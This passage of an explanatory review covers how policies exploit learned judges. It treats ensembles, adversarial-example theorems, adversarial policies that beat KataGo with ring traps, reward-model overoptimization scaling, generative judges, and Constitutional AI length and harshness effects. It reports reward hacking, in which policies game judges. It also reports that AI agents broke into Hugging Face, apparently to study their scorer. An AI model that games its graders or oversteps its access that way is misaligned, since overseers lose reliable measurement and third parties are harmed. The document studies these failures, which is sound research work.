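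Another commenter suggested an *ensemble*, a group of graders trained from different starting points or on different information. The agent would look for plans that all the graders rate highly. Turner objected that the agent would still be trying to trick all of them, and the commenter suspected that a superintelligent agent could succeed.

As a rough calculation, suppose an ensemble has ten graders, each grader wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000, and their errors are independent. All ten will then accept the same bad plan only once in 10^30 plans. But with ten actions per step, there are 10^30 plans of 30 steps, so if nearly all of these are bad, about one of them should fool the whole ensemble. An eleventh grader would make such plans 1,000 times rarer, but planning three steps further ahead would cancel that gain. Trying plans at random would never find the one that works, so the ensemble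 does protect against a weak search. It protects much less if the agent can work out where the graders fail, or if the graders share mistakes. An ensemble of judges did fail in one of the training experiments discussed later.

### What the theory of adversarial examples adds

Much of the evidence for the claim that every learned grader has large errors comes from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after small changes to the pixels. By then researchers had proposed many defences, and new attacks had quickly broken most of them.

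A simple classifier shows how an accurate system can fail this way. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If every pixel changes by the same tiny amount in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel. If every pixel instead changes in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up, and the score moves about 390 times as far as it typically does under the random change. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly when the input changes only slightly. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail on a coordinated change too small for a person to notice.

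Whether a more capable classifier would avoid this weakness depends on why the weakness exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) compares several explanations. For some problems, there may be no robust classifier, in which case greater capability cannot help. But people seem to classify images robustly with few errors, which is evidence against this explanation. Alternatively, a robust classifier may exist but take much more data to learn. On one artificial problem with d input dimensions, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs at least on the order of √d examples. The paper itself proposes that the obstacle may be computation. If the limit is data or computation, a better-trained judge could be harder to fool.

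Shafahi and colleagues looked for cases where no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Their simplest proof uses a sphere. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, extending a hemisphere by 0.1 along the surface increases its share of the area from 50% to about 55%. In 1,001 dimensions, the extended hemisphere covers at least 99.6% of the sphere. Any other region that covers half the sphere grows at least as much when extended by the same distance.

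Now suppose a classifier divides the sphere into classes, and one class takes up no more than half of it. Almost every point in that class then lies close to a point with a different label. For a random example of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a change of at most ε alters its label, is at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where n is the number of dimensions and V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. Nothing in the formula depends on how capable the classifier is.

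However, this theorem counts any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example, even if the different label is correct. A perfect classifier would have such points too, so the theorem shows that class boundaries are close without showing that the classifier makes mistakes near them. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) proposes a stricter definition for this reason. It also finds that useful robust linear classifiers exist at the signal-to-noise level Shafahi and colleagues assumed.

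Results that start from real mistakes are more relevant to a judge. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that many theories derive adversarial examples from a classifier's ordinary test errors. Suppose inputs have 10,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of a mistake. That distance is small, since a typical input lies about 100 from the centre. On such data, even a very accurate judge would have errors close to most of what it grades.

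Text is different. The theorem closest to word edits covers an attacker who can change any k of n inputs by any amount. With probability at least 1 − 2U exp(−k²/n), a random example is either already misclassified or open to such an attack, where U is the peak density of the class. If images of 10,000 pixels were spread evenly, so that U = 1, changing 200 pixels would be enough for at least 96% of them. The theorem assumes continuous values, but similar inequalities hold for sequences of words. The obstacle is U, which is very large for text because sensible text makes up a minute share of all possible word sequences. Since k cannot exceed n, the guarantee disappears once U reaches eⁿ/2. That happens if, on average, fewer than about 37% of the words in the vocabulary would be plausible at each position, and in real text the share is far lower.

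Another assumption is that the classifier labels every input. This one does hold for most language-model judges, which will score almost anything. Letting a judge answer "don't know" would remove the guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still push inputs into that category, but a policy gains nothing by doing so if "don't know" earns no reward.

These theorems also restrict the attacker to small changes, while a policy can produce any output. A judge might pass every test that uses small edits and still overrate an output that looks nothing like a good answer. However, an error may be too hard to find, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that this could prevent attacks in practice. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures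 a change.

No theorem here proves that a language-model judge must have exploitable errors. The evidence for that claim is experimental and includes Wang's half-billion-parameter policy, which learned to pass a judge three times its size while getting nearly every problem wrong. Whether trained agents try to study their graders is also an empirical question. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

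## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weaker opponents

The board game Go is a clean test of whether great skill removes a judge's exploitable errors, because the rules determine the winner without a second model as the gold standard. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

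KataGo, a free program by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. The two main outputs of its neural network are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. The second output is a learned judge of positions. KataGo trains both outputs by playing against itself, so the judge learns to predict the winner.

Before each move, KataGo also runs a tree search. Starting from the current position x, the search steps to whichever move c has the highest

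V(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)),

and repeats this until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. V(c) is the average estimate over the positions examined so far after move c, π(c) is the network's probability for the move, S counts the positions examined from a point onward, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has neglected. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and takes the lowest result. Each trip down the tree is a *visit*, and KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits. Apart from finished games, every estimate in the average comes from the same network, so search corrects the judge only where looking further ahead changes its estimate.

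*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, the paper puts KataGo's rating more than 600 points above the top human player's, which predicts about 97 wins in 100 games.

### Training an opponent against one network

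Wang and colleagues then trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with each evaluation taking about 1/48 as much computation. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so its training favoured whatever beat this one opponent. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict both players' moves, but the adversary's search drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. The adversary could use that network's outputs but not its weights.

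An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers first trained theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. After it reached the strongest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, since a game ends when both players pass. After its last move, KataGo without search estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average lead at about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86. The attack took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it failed when KataGo used even a little search. They blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing and ran the training again.

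The second adversary won all 1,000 test games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of another 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games, under 2% of KataGo's total.

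This adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public Go server where it played over 2,300 games.

### A ring of stones

The second adversary first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring, which the adversary then slowly surrounds from outside. KataGo's network wrongly rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring. In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. Until move 189, it could still have saved the ring with a simple move. In many games, its estimate stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

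The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without changing the best next moves or the likely winner. Many versions of KataGo still changed their estimates of the position dramatically.

People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot available on the server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same attack on several leading Go programs. The weakness is not limited to one network. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman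 programs.

### What more search bought

Letting KataGo search longer is the nearest equivalent in Go to giving a judge more time to think. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits of search. The final version trained against far more search and set deeper traps. In its wins against ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

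More search thus made KataGo harder to beat, but an opponent that trained against the extra search recovered much of the advantage.

### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the updated network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

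In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The table gives the best results for ring attacks on each network. Its last column compares the attacker's total training, including that of any earlier version it started from, with the training of the network it attacked. Tseng and colleagues put this figure at 10% for the original adversary, a little below the first estimate.

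| Network attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
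| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The December 2023 network also had a new weakness. Another attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as the network, got it to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from taking them back. The attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, but fewer when the network searched more.

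In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the result. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games and kept its defences against the earlier ones, but the next attacker then found a slightly different ring. A separate attacker, trained only against the final network, won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of that network's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. This training also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker overall, because the 2022 network beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

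Wu had suggested that the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by building up from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but also lost to ring attacks. Its attacker's 467% share is so high because the transformer had trained only briefly. Most of that computation had gone into the original adversary, and adapting it to the transformer took less than training the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a network faces only opponents that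 play the way it does.

These 2024 experiments appear to be the most recent published tests with newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers have since switched to transformers and reported in September 2026 that training was going well, but there seems to be no published attack on the new networks. The earlier transformer was much weaker and trained for far less time, so its losses don't show whether the new ones have the same flaw.

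### Average skill and worst-case reliability

KataGo's average skill is its mean win rate against the opponents it normally meets, and its worst-case reliability is its lowest win rate against any possible opponent. The 2022 network at 4,096 visits wins close to 100% of its games against human players, but it wins only 2.7% against the adversary, so its worst-case reliability is at most 2.7%. A failed attack would not have shown that KataGo was reliable in the worst case, because a different opponent might have succeeded.

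Go ratings measure each player's average skill with one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. This works only if players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones. The adversary does not fit this pattern because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs.

Tseng and colleagues also measure reliability by the computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. A copy of the player would win half the time, so winning half never needs more than 100% of the player's own training computation. Against the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits, an opponent trained with 9% of the network's training computation won 56% of games, so finding this judge's errors took much less computation than training an equally good player.

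KataGo's training also tests the proposal to improve the judge and agent together, because its player and its judge of positions share one network and improve at the same pace. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already removed the easy exploits. But if both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither is likely to build the trap, and the error can persist through millions of games. Christiano argues that an agent cannot exploit a mistake it shares with its judge. This may protect KataGo during self-play, but not against an opponent that does not share the mistake.

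### Limits of the comparison

The adversary had unusually good access to its victim, because it could query KataGo's network about any position while planning, and KataGo did not change during the attack. A policy in training usually receives only scores from its judge, which makes errors harder to find. However, it may collect a great many scores, and the judge often stays fixed too. Pelrine could use the ring attack without access to the network only because the adversary had already discovered it.

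The reward is also different. Go is zero-sum, so the adversary gains nothing from being overrated. It wins legitimately, because KataGo overrates its own position and plays accordingly. A policy that exploits a language-model judge is rewarded for being overrated. Go therefore shows that a very skilled judge can have large errors that a weaker system can find, but not that training a policy on a judge's scores will find them. Evidence for that has to come from experiments with language models, including one in which an 8-billion-parameter policy fooled far larger judges.

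Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere, because the programs play far better than people, the legal moves are few, and self-play already trains them against an opponent trying to win. A language-model judge has to score almost any text, so a policy has many more places to look for errors. However, the judge learns from text written by a huge number of people, rather than only from games against itself, so it may lack the kind of blind spot that self-play leaves.

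## Reward models of different sizes under increasing selection pressure

Training a policy on a judge's scores usually builds up pressure more gradually than the attacks on KataGo did. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how well reward models withstand that pressure as it grows. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its labels. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations of following written instructions. The judges ranged from 1/400 to 2.5 times the size of the policy.

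One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how the winning answer can change as n grows. A judge with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from ten answers (gold-standard score 0.48), a sentence about tornadoes from 100 (−0.34), and one about potholes from 30,000 (0.55). The judge's own score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95. Results for a single question vary this much, so Gao and colleagues averaged over many. The gold standard is also only a model, and it scored the pothole answer above the correct one, "A sponge".

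### How far selection moves the policy

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, rank all the policy's possible answers by the judge's score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An answer wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). With n = 10, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about nine times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 50 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. The n contributes log n. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the rest contributes −(n − 1)/n. The formula assumes that no two answers tie.

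For n = 10, the KL divergence is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. For n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so multiplying the number of samples by 100 only about quadruples the divergence. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, to measure selection pressure. d roughly doubles, from 1.18 at n = 10 to 2.43 at n = 1,000.

### The two curves

Let R be the average gold-standard score, counted from zero at the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit their results:

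- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α is the initial rate at which the true score rises, and β controls how quickly the judge's errors cancel the improvement. Each combination of judge and method has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying many, without deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

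The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the entire gain is gone, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than the policy's ordinary ones. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples, and the maximum score is 1. If a better judge halves β, the peak moves to d = 4 and the maximum score doubles. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples, so in practice a developer using this judge would never see the decline.

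Reinforcement learning can go much further than sampling. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses the entire gain at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. In the experiments, both the rise and the fall took much more KL divergence than with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the pressure that different methods apply. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, while a small change in the right direction can have a large effect. When they plotted the true score against the judge's score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

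In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Larger judges, more labels and fresher labels

With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every judge, so a larger judge helped only by lowering β. The curve therefore peaks later and higher with a larger judge, but it still turns down eventually as long as β is above zero. The fits show no distinct change at the point where the judge becomes as large as the policy.

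More labels also helped, though α and β followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the judges' average error on new comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

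Larger judges did not need noticeably fewer labels to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues noted in their 2022 version that this result contradicted some of their other internal findings. In the version published in 2023, they wrote only that it might be an artifact of their set-up.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers a theory of how much labels can help. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the true scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so a judge can do no better than find the best of those 2M. On average, the best lies at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by less than 40%. The theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only about as fast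 as log M.

The paper's experiments fit the theory well. Over that 500-fold range of M, the peak true score grew roughly in line with √(log M), far more slowly than M or √M. For the smallest judge, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. The limit doesn't apply exactly to a real judge, which generalizes from one answer to similar ones and uses knowledge from its earlier training. Still, the limit suggests that collecting more labels of the same kind soon brings diminishing returns.

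Fresh labels may do more. Suppose developers retrain the judge k times at equal intervals, each time on answers from the current policy, and each new judge follows the same curve from its own starting point. Each stage covers a distance d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the true score. The k stages together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single fixed judge would deliver. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction without testing it, and it must fail for large k because the formula is wrong at very short distances.

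Reddy M and Karmakar trained a policy with GRPO and checked its outputs by executing them. Against a fixed reward model, the true reward fell by 90% while the reward model's score rose. They then repeatedly refitted the same kind of reward model during training, using the true results for a tenth of the outputs, and the true reward ended six times as high. Refitting it on labels from a language-model judge worked less well. A judge can therefore become much harder to exploit without getting larger, provided someone can supply true labels for the policy's current outputs.

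### A larger policy

If a judge has to be as capable as its policy to resist exploitation, a larger policy should exploit the same judge sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one while keeping the same 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the judge's score and the true score. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

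Making the policy five times as large relative to the judge had little effect on exploitation, while making the judge larger reduced it. This counts against the ratio of their sizes being what matters. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues called this evidence "very preliminary" when they announced the paper. They also thought none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately. A policy that could might not follow this pattern.

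Developers often try to limit exploitation by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested this penalty with a policy and a judge of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the judge's score but left the true score unchanged. Its effect on the true score was equivalent to stopping training early.

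A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the two procedures must produce different policies, because the judge scored them differently. Gao guessed that training with a penalty might allow more exploitation because it takes more steps to reach the same distance. He and his co-authors were less confident in this finding than in their others, because it depended on the training settings.

### Why the true score falls

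Imperfect judgment alone does not explain the decline. In Reddy M and Karmakar's model, the judge's scores and the true values are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and best-of-n sampling achieves a fraction ρ of the gain it would achieve with a perfect judge. If both are measured in standard deviations from their means, each answer's true value equals ρ times the judge's score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. The remainder still averages zero when the highest-scoring answer is chosen, so that answer's expected true value is ρ times its score.

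A judge with ρ = 0.5 has to choose from about 570 answers to match a perfect judge's choice from ten. If the perfect judge chooses from n answers, the number required approaches n^(1/ρ²) for large n, which is n⁴ when ρ = 0.5. But under this rule, more selection always helps as long as ρ is above zero.

Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by treating the judge's score as the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under that assumption, selection raises both the true score and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the true score rises more slowly than the judge's score but never falls. In their experiments it did fall, so the judges' errors must have been of some other kind.

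Rare, very large errors by the judge can make the selected answer's quality fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the judge's error has a *heavy tail* and exceeds z standard deviations of quality in a share 1/z² of answers. The largest error is then typically around 10 standard deviations among 100 answers and around 100 among 10,000, while the best quality grows only from about 2.5 to 3.9. The error therefore almost always determines which answer wins, and because it is independent of quality, the winner is close to an average answer. When the winning score c is large, the winner's expected quality is about 3/c, which is 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at a score of 100. With few candidates, quality still has some influence, so the gain from selection first rises and then shrinks toward zero as candidates are added.

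A KL penalty offers little protection against errors of this kind. The starting policy gives an answer that the judge overrates by a million or more only once in a trillion tries. A policy that gives such answers once in 1,000 tries, and otherwise behaves the same, would have an average score at least 1,000 higher and almost the same average quality. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would be at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or about 0.028, which is less than a sixth of the divergence produced by choosing the better of two answers. Training might not find this policy, however, because the starting policy so rarely produces the overrated answers.

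Many language-model judges can't make errors this large, because they choose between two answers or give a mark from 1 to 10. Selection can still fail with these judges if most of the answers that get top marks are bad. Errors unrelated to quality, even unlimited ones, only return the policy's true score to its starting level. The best-of-n formula puts the true score below that level when d exceeds α/β, which requires the judge to favour answers that are worse than average.

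Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to judges scoring answers unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the judge learns to reward length, and optimization then pushes the policy toward answers so long that the extra words no longer help. On this interpretation, β falls with size because larger judges generalize better to unfamiliar answers. That would explain the smooth trend, but the experiments did not test this explanation separately.

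### Judges that write their verdicts

The judges in these experiments output a single number. Developers now often use *generative* reward models instead, which are language models that write a verdict and can reason before giving it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on short stories.

All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, which it did correctly for 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled further pairs to train the judges. At each step, a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt. The training method, online DPO (direct preference optimization), made the story that the judge preferred more likely and the other less likely.

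Raychev and colleagues gave policies Elo ratings based on which stories the gold standard chose. When judges gave only a verdict, the highest rating for a 4-billion-parameter policy was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The 231-point gap between the lowest and highest of these ratings means that the gold standard would choose the higher-rated policy's story about 79% of the time. Making the judge larger therefore kept improving the results well beyond the size of the policy.

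These runs show a higher peak, but they don't show how much later it comes, because training ended before much of a decline could appear. Each run lasted about 460 steps, and the three peaks came at steps 420, 460 and 430. In a separate set of runs, weakening the pull toward the starting policy generally raised the gold-standard rating, which also suggests that the policies had room to improve.

The decline was clearer with judges that reasoned first. In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters trained for 460 steps against a fixed judge of the same size. From step 320 onward, the judge's rating of the policy rose by 163 points while the gold standard's rating fell by 301. The gold standard would have preferred the earlier policy's story to the later one's about 85% of the time. So a judge as large as its policy did not prevent exploitation in this run. Among reasoning judges, one with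 8 billion parameters also did slightly better than one with 14 billion, so the benefit of size was less regular than in Gao's experiments.

Policy size also mattered more. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao and colleagues did not find that larger policies peak earlier, but the two results may not conflict. Gao and colleagues measured the peak by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and the largest policy may have moved further with each step. Under judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies just did better.

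The more accurate judge often did not train the better policy. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained against them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size, but that may not hold for generative judges. Two judges with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different pairs, and some mistakes change the policy much more than others. The policy's stories also become less like the ones used to measure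 accuracy as training continues.

The evidence for larger judges is less conclusive than the ratings suggest, because Raychev and colleagues ran each combination of policy and judge only once. The gold standard also comes from the same model family as the judges and supplied their labels, so a larger judge may score well partly because it reproduces more of the gold standard's preferences, including its mistakes. When both the policy and the verdict-only judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, and the gold standard apparently did not penalize the repetition.

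Raychev and colleagues also used a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose those from verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold standard's ranking. No person rated the stories. Gao's experiments have the same limitation, since a judge could match their gold standard perfectly and still reward answers that only look good to people. Their set-up leaves out this mismatch between labels and human intent, which Gao and colleagues thought plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

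## Constitutional training and the pull of length, confidence and flattery

Human raters sometimes prefer an answer because it is longer, more confident or more agreeable, and a judge that learns from their choices may learn these preferences too. Replacing the raters with a model that follows written rules is one possible remedy. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described the method in *Constitutional AI*.

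### Training on written principles

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers sent harmful requests to an assistant trained only to be helpful. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then showed the assistant one of 16 written principles and had it criticize its answer and write a better one. The revised wifi answer advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. They collected four rounds of revision for each of about 183,000 requests and trained a new model to imitate the revised answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

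The second stage is reinforcement learning. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a *feedback model* compares them using a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. Bai and colleagues combined about 183,000 of these labels with 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on the mixture and used its scores as the reward.

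The largest policy and the model that labelled its answers each had 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues expected AI supervision to keep working as policies improved only if the supervisor kept pace in capability and stayed aligned with its designers' goals. On 438 test comparisons, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer, and the larger ones did better still when they wrote out their reasoning first.

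Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The earlier policy often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because its labellers had rewarded evasive answers. The new policy almost never did this, so the AI labels avoided a fault that human labels had introduced. However, the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers, but not the earlier labellers, to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless ones that avoided the subject.

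### What happened when training ran too long

With too much training, the policy became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful requests. It also added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to those requests. A likely reason is that the principles have the judge pick the *less* harmful of two answers without setting a point at which an answer is harmless enough, so a sterner condemnation or another kind word can keep winning the comparison.

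Bai and colleagues changed the labels by rewording some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers and by drawing a principle at random for each comparison instead of always using the same one. They also used the feedback model's probabilities as labels instead of recording only which answer it preferred.

That last change did not work when the feedback model reasoned before choosing, because its reasoning usually committed it to one answer and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the usual formula for preference models, a 99% label trains the model to score the two answers log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 points apart, while a 60% label trains it to score them only 0.4 points apart. The smaller gap reduces the reward the policy can gain from extreme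 answers.

These fixes seemed to help, but the evidence for most of them comes from reading sample answers. The paper doesn't measure how much exploitation remained or how much training it took to appear. Harshness and stock phrases are also easier to spot than undue length, confidence or agreement, because a longer, surer or more agreeable answer is sometimes better.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies against reward models on three sets of comparisons. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. WebGPT has questions with human labels, Stack has technical questions with labels based on users' votes, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote one answer to be good and one to be bad. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes.

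| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
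| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. On new comparisons, it agreed with the raters 61.5% of the time, less than six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found that they learned little from most comparisons, and that the comparisons they learned easily were mostly ones where the raters had preferred the longer answer.

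To find how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after, so the 2% figure is uncertain. A run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy gave 15%.

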